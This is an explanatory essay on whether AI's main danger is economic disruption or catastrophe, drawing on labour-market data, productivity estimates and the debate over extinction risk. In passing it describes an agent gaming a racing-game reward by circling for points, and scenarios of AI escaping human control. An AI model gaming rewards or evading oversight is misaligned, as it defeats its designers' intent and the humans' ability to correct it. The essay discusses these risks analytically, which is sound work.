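# Is the main danger of AI economic disruption or catastrophe?

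## What do the two claims say, and who makes them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought. The present debate centres on general-purpose systems, in which a single model can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Nearly everyone who studies these systems expects some harm as well as benefits, but they disagree about which harm deserves the most concern. Many economists and commentators point to lost jobs, inequality and the concentration of power. Other researchers, including some who run AI companies or used to work for them, fear that AI could kill enormous numbers of people or permanently escape human control.

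The dispute involves two claims that people often make together. The ranking claim is that economic and social harm from AI matters more than catastrophe. The knowledge claim is that nobody yet understands the dangers of AI well. Neither claim implies the other, though they seem to support each other. Anyone who holds both needs to explain how they can rank dangers that nobody understands well.

### The basic terms

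Economic disruption means large losses of jobs, wages or bargaining power, and the resulting inequality, caused by the use of AI. This excludes some dangers that worry economists, such as a bust in AI investment, which would come from building AI rather than using it. Duncan Weldon turns to this danger in the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), after setting the extinction scenario aside. The largest data-centre companies look set to invest around $800 billion in 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 1.8% of US GDP that year to 2.8% in 2028. A crash after such a boom could put many people out of work even if no AI system had ever replaced a worker.

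Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could probably rebuild, so it would not count as existential. Writers often shorten existential risk to "x-risk", and "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI wipes out humanity.

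Those terms measure how severe the harm is, while others describe how it comes about. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of AI, as when someone uses a model's instructions to make and release a biological weapon. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives a harmless example in which developers rewarded an agent for collecting points in a racing game, and it went round in circles collecting them and never tried to win the race. Loss of control is when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, adds that there is then "no clear path to regaining control". Misalignment can lead to loss of control,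 and many accounts of how this would happen involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Misuse need not be catastrophic (most of it is fraud and the like), and a misaligned system may do no more harm than losing a race. A loss of jobs large enough to bring down major institutions would meet the definition of a catastrophe, so the terms don't neatly separate economic dangers from deadly ones.

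### From the extinction statement to "AI fear itself"

Fear of extinction from AI predates current AI technology, but it became a public cause in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed.

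The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* compares the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention unemployment, so a signatory could consistently think job losses the more pressing problem. Its preamble acknowledges a broad range of urgent risks and explains that the statement was needed because people found the most severe ones difficult to talk about. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, spoke of addressing both immediate risks, such as misinformation, and the threat to human existence.

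Brookings reported in July 2025 that policymakers at that year's AI summit in Paris had shifted their focus away from existential risk, and Brookings approved of the change.

The subject came back in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic over the possibility that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). His post drew 159 million views (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). On 10 September, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Within days the heads of leading AI companies were calling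 for a slowdown.

In the summary line of his 11 September column, *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti (2026), warns against "blindly believing advocates who say AI could kill us". He says those who do so miss some real risks, such as economic and societal destabilisation as AI changes how people work and communicate. Read strictly, this is a complaint about where attention goes, which Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School has also complained about. Albergotti's warning leaves open whether extinction is a real risk too. Still, the word "real" and the headline both suggest that he considers economic and societal disruption the greater danger, although the headline, taken literally, would dismiss fears of unemployment as well.

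Some of the resistance to warnings of extinction comes from distrust of the people giving them. Weldon mentions cynics who suspect that AI companies want to advertise the power of their products before selling shares to the public. Newton accepts that the companies are flawed messengers but argues that people should take the warnings seriously anyway. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to discount a company's testimony, but it doesn't show how large the danger is, and it applies less to a researcher who has just given up his job.

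### Why neither claim implies the other

Someone can accept the ranking claim and reject the knowledge claim. They may think we understand how AI works and its limits well enough to rule out a takeover, and put jobs first for that reason. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on AI and cybersecurity, comes close to the first part of this view in ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). He argues that shortages of computing power and good data hold AI back, sees no plausible path by which a model improves itself beyond human control, and calls the hype about existential risk "disproportionate to its likelihood". That judgment requires some view of how likely existential catastrophe is.

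Others accept the knowledge claim but draw no such ranking from it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how much he ought to worry, and the stakes were high enough that he wanted as many people as possible to think about it. Geoffrey Irving (2026), who was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a similar admission in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* but reaches a far more drastic conclusion. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and says that the figure is not meant to be precise and reflects how many fundamental debates remain open. Since he does not expect anyone to settle them in time, he wants a pause in development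 now. A critic may fairly ask why unresolved debates should yield 50% rather than 5%, but the example still shows that ignorance does not automatically lead to putting the economy first.

The economic effects of AI are also uncertain. The economist Roger Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that AI may transform the world in ways that "defy our comprehension". He particularly fears that higher productivity will come with a concentration of power that undermines political institutions, and he describes all current predictions of AI's disruptive social impact as informed speculation. One organiser of the economists' statement of July 2026 likened the situation to "driving in the fog", according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

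The two claims are in tension. Ranking two dangers requires at least a rough estimate of each, and the more fully the knowledge claim holds, the fewer such estimates there are. A defender of both claims can soften the conflict by offering the ranking as a guess, or by arguing that we know more about economic disruption, because economists have long experience of automation and nobody has ever observed human extinction. That is a reasonable point about evidence, but it only shows that economic disruption is the better understood danger. A further argument is needed to show that it is also the greater danger.

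### Four meanings of "main danger"

Ignorance undermines a ranking of the two dangers more or less depending on what "main" means. It can mean most likely, largest in expected loss, soonest, or easiest to act on, so people who use the word differently can agree on every fact and still disagree about which danger is the main one.

Take an invented case. Harm A has a 60% chance of happening and would cost 1 unit of whatever one is counting. Harm B has a 2% chance and would cost 100 units. If the main danger is the most likely one, it is obviously A. The expected loss of a harm is its probability multiplied by its cost:

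Harm A: 0.60 × 1 = 0.6

Harm B: 0.02 × 100 = 2.0

By that measure B is more than three times as large.

Now suppose we know only that the probability of B is between 0.1% and 10%. Its expected loss could then be anything from 0.1 to 10 units. A and B have equal expected losses if B's probability is 0.6%, which is well inside that range, so we can't tell which expected loss is greater. A is still clearly more likely, since its probability is 60%. So if the knowledge claim is true, we may be unable to rank the two harms by expected loss even though we can rank them by likelihood.

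Likelihood and expected loss are easy to confuse. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) defines risk as the probability of a harmful event (hazard) times the value of what is exposed to it (exposure) times how susceptible that is to harm (vulnerability). This is an expected-loss formula. Yet he argues for focusing on other harms partly because mundane ones are far more likely, which is a point about likelihood alone. Under his formula, an unlikely event could still be the greatest risk if every human life were exposed, which he concedes is possible. His better objection is that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard for anyone to sensibly give it a probability. That amounts to the knowledge claim again, and it rules out low estimates as much as high ones.

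Gowers points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, because more than eight billion people are alive. If harms are compared by expected loss, even a very small probability of extinction can therefore outweigh almost any ordinary harm. Some readers will take this as a reason for urgency, while others will suspect that the conclusion depends on the size of the loss and hardly at all on evidence.

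If the main danger is the soonest one, the answer depends on a forecast. Brookings argued that policymakers should give most of their effort to more urgent harms because AI with general intelligence seemed remote and progress had slowed. That premise is now out of date. Even Daron Acemoglu, an economist skeptical of the industry's promises, now credits the leading models with genuine advances in mathematics. *The Problem* (2024), published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not rule out smarter-than-human AI arriving within a year or two. MIRI's researchers expect such AI to bring unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade. Irving thinks that human actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. A reader who accepts such forecasts can't put catastrophe second merely because it is further off. Lead time also matters, since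 a danger ten years away that takes nine years to prepare for leaves less slack than one three years away that takes one year.

The last meaning is the danger that people can do the most about. In the invented case, suppose that a given effort could cut the chance of harm A from 60% to 50%, which saves 0.1 units in expectation. The same effort would save as much if it lowered the chance of harm B from 2% to 1.9%. Someone who thinks that governments know how to help displaced workers but have no idea how to make a superintelligence safe can therefore put the economy first without judging which danger is larger. This is probably the most coherent way to hold both the ranking claim and the knowledge claim, because it makes ignorance a reason for the ranking. Its weakness is that people can do research to reduce that ignorance.

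### People who fit neither camp

Many participants hold mixed views, which is less surprising once likelihood, size, timing and room for action are considered separately. Das doubts that AI will escape human control but sees a real risk that it lets malicious people do harm on an unprecedented scale. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, told ABC News that he lends credence to the scenario of AI escaping control, but that there is much uncertainty about whether AI could improve itself in a rapid loop. Brookings would deal with urgent harms first but holds that developers must eventually face the existential ones.

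Acemoglu is perhaps the hardest to place. In *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that he rejects both those who are sure that AI will be good for everybody and those who deny that it can do anything. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu asks whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", and says that the dangers to watch for and the policies to adopt both depend on the answer. Gans reads him as answering the latter. On this reading, Acemoglu accepts that current models do things their makers did not intend, but not that they are on the way to surpassing people at everything. His gravest warning is about work. He told Lichtenberg that he did not think a liberal democracy could survive if 50 to 70% of people lost their jobs and felt dispensable.

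## How much economic disruption has AI caused, and how much is forecast?

AI's effect on employment so far is far smaller than the job losses that Acemoglu thinks would end liberal democracy. At the end of 2026, the United States has low unemployment and few layoffs. The clearest sign of harm is that employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI does well. Forecasts for the coming years range from a half-percentage-point rise in unemployment to rates that the country has not sustained since the Great Depression.

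### How automation affects employment

A job consists of several tasks, and a machine can usually do some of them before it can do them all. The employer then needs fewer people for the same output, which economists call displacement. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service kiosks and one employee to oversee them. This raises output per worker and eliminates three jobs.

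Higher productivity also creates jobs. The shop's costs fall, so its customers or owners have more money, and they spend some of it on things that other people make. Employment can even rise in the industry that automated, if lower prices raise sales enough. Suppose AI lets each lawyer do twice as much work and legal fees fall by half. The profession will need as many lawyers as before only if clients buy twice as much legal work. Tawil is unsure that firms would become twice as litigious. He also quotes the MIT economist David Autor, who considers demand for healthcare, education and computer code almost limitless. In farming, demand grew much more slowly than productivity, and employment collapsed.

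Then there are tasks that nobody did before the machine arrived. Someone has to install it, check its output and sell the products it makes possible. About 60% of US jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted automated industrial equipment between 1994 and 2018 and increased their employment by 23%, because they used the equipment to make new products. (Some of that growth may have come at the expense of competitors, so the whole industry need not have gained.)

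Employment rises when extra demand and new tasks create more work for people than machines take over. In the long run this has happened, but no economic law guarantees that it will continue. Employment would fall if machines learned the new tasks as quickly as people did.

### Acemoglu's productivity formula

In 2024 Acemoglu published *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which became a standard reference for people who expected modest effects. It boils the question down to two numbers:

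Productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the paper, Acemoglu took from earlier research the estimates that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that automation would pay for itself in about 23% of those. He put the saving in labour costs at about 27% by averaging the results of experiments. Labour makes up a little more than half the cost of the tasks, so the total cost saving is about 14.4%.

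Share of tasks affected: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

Productivity gain: 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

This is a gain of about two-thirds of 1% over ten years, too small to distinguish from the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

The result depends heavily on the inputs, which described the AI of 2023. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two factors but draws them from more recent studies. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Goldman Sachs economists assume that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%, more than twenty times Acemoglu's figure, though over a longer period.

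The formula is an approximation that holds only for small changes, so better inputs would not make it accurate if AI could do most tasks. Suppose AI affected 80% of tasks and cut their cost by 90%. The formula gives a gain of 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%. But producing the same goods would cost only 28% as much as before, so the same resources could produce about 3.6 times as much, a gain of more than 250%. The formula can never give more than 100%, even for an economy in which everything has become almost free to make. It also keeps each task's share of spending fixed, whereas in such an economy the few tasks that still needed people would take up a much larger share. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a related criticism, that the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but sets aside the most important channels. Faster scientific research is one of them. A productivity figure also does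 not show how many people will have jobs.

Acemoglu has since raised his estimate of how much work AI can do. Late in 2024 he thought it would be ready to take over, or heavily aid, around 5% of jobs within a decade, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that progress over the past year had surprised him and that AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, with huge disruptive effects. Guggenheim summarizes this as a likely displacement of 10% of jobs, which goes further than the quotation, since a person can keep a job for years after a machine becomes able to do it.

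### The labour market in late 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the workforce shrank by about 178,000, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so a low rate can hide some weakness. There is little sign that AI caused the job losses. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000 and government 12,000, and chatbots cannot do physical work such as cleaning hotel rooms or driving vans. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, partly because of investment in AI. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker lost purchasing power, though the report does not establish why.

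A more direct measure is the number of layoffs that companies blame on AI. Goldman counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), or about 5,000 a month. US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to Labor Department data cited in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). So companies blame AI for roughly 0.3% of layoffs.

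The count leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that never appear and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's own model, which is meant to capture the net effect, put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. The count may also include layoffs that had other causes, since executives would rather tell investors about new technology than about poor sales. In a similar tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, AI accounted for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so the swing probably reflects a few large announcements and changes in how companies explain layoffs.

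Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Lichtenberg warns against comparing this figure directly with the layoffs, because it is an estimate and the work ends when the buildings are finished. Still, building AI has so far had a larger measurable effect on employment than using it.

The best evidence of harm comes from the payroll company ADP's records on millions of US workers, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyse through June 2026 in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They rank occupations by exposure, meaning roughly how much of the work AI could do, and compare people of the same age in more and less exposed occupations. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones. Tawil reports a figure of 16% from the November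 2025 version of the paper, so the gap has widened. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

The 19% measures employment of young people in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, not the share of young people who have lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 105, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the exposed ones had fallen from 100 to about 85. If the less exposed had grown to 120, the exposed would be at about 97, only slightly below where they began. ADP's figures in July showed employment of this age group in exposed occupations actually falling, by more than 4% a year. Few of these people were laid off. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors think most of the adjustment comes from employers hiring fewer young workers, which fits a labour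 market where new claims for unemployment benefit are near record lows but hiring is slow.

Other figures point to a small effect or none. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reports for ADP that total employment in the most exposed occupations was 0.1% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, compared with growth of 1.1% in the least exposed. Tawil notes that reputable researchers dispute whether AI has affected the labour market at all, and cites the Budget Lab at Yale, which has tracked how fast the mix of occupations is changing and found no clear break since ChatGPT appeared. These findings can be true even if hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations has fallen severely, because that group is too small a part of the workforce to change a national total much.

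### Why it is hard to blame AI for a lost job

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was one of several changes that young office workers faced that year. The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates sharply, and technology companies began to regret how many people they had hired during the pandemic. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) mentions other studies that find weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was not available for most of that year, so it could not have caused any weakening before November.

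Comparing people of the same age deals with part of this problem, because a bad year for graduates will not open a gap between more and less exposed occupations if it hurts everyone in their twenties equally. The economist John Cochrane suggested in an interview with the Cato Institute that many graduates hold degrees that prepare them badly for a technological workplace. This might explain why they struggle, but not why the gap has kept widening since 2025. A shock that hits software companies harder than hospitals, such as higher interest rates, is a more serious rival explanation, because programming is among the most exposed occupations.

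The comparison can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose someone who would have become a programmer trains as an electrician instead and finds work at a data centre. Employment in exposed jobs falls by one and employment in less exposed jobs rises by one, so the gap widens by two even though total employment stays the same.

Economists disagree about which jobs are exposed to AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*). Two use records of what people do with the AI models Claude and Microsoft Copilot. The others use experts' judgments of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's rating of its own usefulness, and mentions of AI in job advertisements. Slok found that the measures differed most on the jobs people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. The size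 of the effect a study finds can therefore depend partly on which measure it uses.

The Stanford result is still useful evidence despite these problems. The sample is very large, the effect has grown with each revision, and it appears among beginners, as one would expect, because their work depends more on routine tasks and less on experience. The most reasonable reading is that AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, though nobody can yet cleanly separate its effect from that of other causes.

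### Three camps of forecasters

Tawil sorts the prominent forecasts into three camps, which he calls the alarmed, the patient and the excited. They part company over two questions.

| Camp | When will AI do many work tasks reliably? | How strongly will new jobs appear? | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Weakly | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek, Sam Altman |
| Patient | In more than 10 years | Moderately | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu |
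| Excited | Views vary | Strongly | Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, David Autor |

People who worry about economic disruption can point to AI's performance on realistic work tasks. OpenAI's economists built GDPval, a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which took about seven hours each to complete. On a subset of 220, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than a human's 83% of the time. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and doing a self-contained assignment well is less demanding than doing a whole job. Even with those caveats, the result suggests that AI threatens more than clerical work.

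The patient camp replies that AI does much worse when the work is long and messy. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that would take a person several days, the best system Tawil mentions completed only about 4% to a human standard in March 2026. He also cites the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, but that evidence is already dated. Frontier models scored under 1% when the test came out in March, and by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The patient camp's stronger arguments are about reliability and adoption. If a model is right 99% of the time but nobody knows which 1% is wrong, someone has to check everything. Companies also take years to reorganise around a new tool.

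The excited camp includes Andreessen, a venture capitalist who has written that technology never destroys jobs, and Autor, who says only that AI could restore middle-class work if people use it well. Autor calls this an argument about what is possible, not a forecast. Both argue that lower costs create demand and that whatever AI cannot do becomes more valuable. This argument weakens as AI becomes able to do more.

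Forecasts differ widely. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Acemoglu calls the claim about entry-level jobs unrealistic, and Amodei has since acknowledged that when AI automates 90% of a job, people may do more of the remaining 10%. At about the time of Amodei's prediction, Goldman expected unemployment to rise by only about half a percentage point during the transition. Its estimate of the share of workers AI will displace rose from 6–7% in August 2025 to as much as 9% in October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

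It may seem odd that one bank could forecast the displacement of one worker in eleven and hardly any unemployment. The explanation is that displaced workers usually find other jobs. Suppose that the 9% lose their jobs evenly over ten years, or 0.9% of workers a year, and that each takes six months to find another:

Extra unemployment: 0.9% × 0.5 years = 0.45 percentage points

Now suppose that employers make the same cuts in two years and that each search takes a full year:

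Extra unemployment: 4.5% × 1 year = 4.5 percentage points

The speed at which workers are displaced matters about as much as the number displaced. That number is the same in both cases, but in the second, unemployment would more than double from its present level.

Goldman's economists have reason to expect AI job cuts to come suddenly, during a recession. Joseph Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady during expansions but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. If AI follows this pattern, today's calm is little guide to what will happen in the next recession. Goldman expects larger effects only after 2027. A critic could object that such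 a forecast is hard to refute, because each quiet year can be counted as a year of waiting, but the next downturn would test it.

In *Don't Panic*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Higgins (2026) gives reasons to distrust all such numbers. In 2023 the World Economic Forum projected that automation would destroy 83 million jobs and create 69 million by 2027. Its 2025 survey projected that AI and related technology would create 11 million jobs and replace 9 million. The two projections cover different technologies, but the first implies a net loss of jobs and the second a net gain. A Senate report warned that AI could replace up to 97 million US jobs within ten years, an estimate that Senator Bernie Sanders had obtained from ChatGPT.

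### "We Must Act Now" and its critics

On 13 July 2026 a group of economists presented this uncertainty as a reason to act in a short statement, "We Must Act Now". They say AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They list large-scale job losses among the risks and large gains in living standards among the opportunities. They therefore call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the change and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

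Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed it. The signatories, who disagree about a great deal else, include Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz on the left, the libertarian-leaning Tyler Cowen, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Acemoglu, who had spent years playing down AI's effect on productivity. They were probably all willing to sign because the statement commits them to so little. Mordecai Kurz of Stanford signed it and then told Guggenheim that it was too weak, because it sets out no principle for governments to follow.

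The organisers admit how little they know. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, Brynjolfsson says that AI's capabilities are advancing far faster than economists' understanding of what they imply. Korinek adds that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

Cochrane, a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, finds the exercise embarrassing. He told the Cato Institute that non-economists worry first about job loss with any new technology, and that the unknown dangers of AI matter more. He said monks found other things to do after printing arrived, as did wagon drivers after the steam engine. He thinks people who fear permanent unemployment are assuming there is only a fixed amount of work, and that wages are a better thing to worry about. He also accuses the signatories of skipping a step their own profession teaches, which is to identify a market failure and show that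 a regulation would correct it before asking the government to intervene.

His sharpest criticism is that the signatories say they do not know what AI will do, yet want to steer it. The objection has no force against their call to study AI, since research is a sensible response to ignorance, but it is much stronger against steering. To favour uses of AI that complement workers, an official must be able to recognise them in advance, and the same coding tool may help one programmer and replace another. The signatories do have an answer on market failure, although it is not in the statement. A company that automates saves on wages, while the worker, the town and the unemployment office bear much of the cost of the adjustment, so the company may automate faster than is good for society as a whole.

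Cochrane would wait for the effects to appear before dealing with them. This is good advice if they appear gradually and people can recover from them, but worse if most of the losses arrive in a single recession, because designing a programme of retraining or wage support takes longer than laying people off.

### How bad could it get, and could it be reversed?

Even a mild transition would do lasting harm to some people. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei of people who have lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025. They took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new job, and were roughly ten percentage points more likely to still be unemployed after a year. Using individual records going back to 1979, Mei found effects of similar size in earlier waves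 of automation. In those waves, the earnings of people who lost jobs to technology grew more slowly for years. Over ten years, young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the rest.

Mei's finding that the young adapt better seems to conflict with the Stanford study because the two cover different people. Mei follows workers who lost their jobs, so his figures exclude graduates who were never hired.

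History gives some reason for confidence about overall employment. Higgins notes that US manufacturing employment fell from 19.5 million in 1979 to 17.9 million in 1989, while the working-age population grew by about 13%. Yet unemployment was lower in 1989 than in 1979, because new work in services more than made up for the losses. Recovery can come too late for some displaced workers, though. Hand-weavers' wages and employment fell sharply as power looms spread. Higgins cites the historian James Bessen, who found that textile workers' real wages stagnated for three decades before 1860 and rose substantially only afterwards.

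Retraining has a mixed record. Tawil reports that the benefits of one important US programme faded over time, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Technical and health courses have raised wages more than courses in sales or service, but technical occupations are now among the most exposed to AI. Nobody can say with confidence which skills will still be scarce in ten years. Tawil is more hopeful about wage insurance, which pays people who take a lower-paid job. If someone goes from $60,000 a year to $45,000, a scheme that covers half the difference would pay $7,500 a year. Research on workers who lost jobs to foreign trade suggests that wage insurance raises their earnings in the long term. The insurance also doesn't require officials to guess which occupations will grow.

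Both remedies assume that workers have other jobs to move to. Korinek told Transformer he fears that intelligent machines will learn any new job faster than people and do it more efficiently, leaving workers "nothing to switch to". Defenders of the historical view reply that people would still have a comparative advantage, meaning that it would be profitable to leave them whatever work machines were relatively worst at. They are right that people could still find useful work, but comparative advantage doesn't ensure that the work would pay enough to live on. If a machine could do the same work for a dollar an hour, few employers would offer a person much more.

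In that case, people would have to get their income from redistribution instead of wages. The economy could afford this, because such cheap labour would make it very rich, and governments could tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an income. Governments already do something similar for pensioners, but pensioners can vote, and most have children who work and pay taxes. People whose labour nobody needed would depend on the goodwill of the machines' owners, and might lack the political power to insist on their share.

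## Why would slow adoption make economic and social harms the main concern?

AI could make human labour unnecessary only if employers, hospitals and governments handed their work over to it, however well it performed in tests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists in Tawil's patient camp, expect that to take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, argues that inequality, concentrated power and similar harms therefore matter more than catastrophe.

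Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, a category in which they include electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on what people and institutions do with it, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word "normal" has misled some readers. The view doesn't require AI to stop improving, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who accepted it because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it.

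### Why use lags behind capability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and getting those products into everyday use. A test score measures the methods. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, while preparing a legal filing takes judgment that is hard to grade.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in consequential work. The two authors had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways their developers miss. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether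 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on a diagnosis a doctor had already made. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration exist to catch errors of this kind, and their checks take time.

Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes can hurt people. AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, with better driving producing better data, but this took more than two decades because each round put people in danger.

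Organisations have to change too. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Much of a company's knowledge is not written down, so each company may have to work out for itself how to use AI.

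The same gap appeared in early figures for generative AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that an hour of use raised output by about a quarter:

Low estimate: 0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125%

High estimate: 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%

Use has grown since then, but surveys that count everyone who has tried a chatbot still overstate how much work depends on it.

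### Why people would keep control

The fear of losing control is that AI will gain power as it becomes more capable, and that people will then be unable to take that power back. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing. Many people who expect superintelligence assume that it will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining that much power.

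Gradual adoption helps with this because a system has to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. Companies can also audit and monitor their systems, limit each one's access, and install circuit breakers that stop a system automatically. The two authors expect such supervision to become a growing part of human work.

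"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that market forces will encourage caution, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The paper concedes that social media companies had less reason to be careful, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a news feed than a crash to a car.

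They are also confident because they doubt that AI can ever be much more capable than people who use AI themselves. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction is wrong, their case for human control is weaker.

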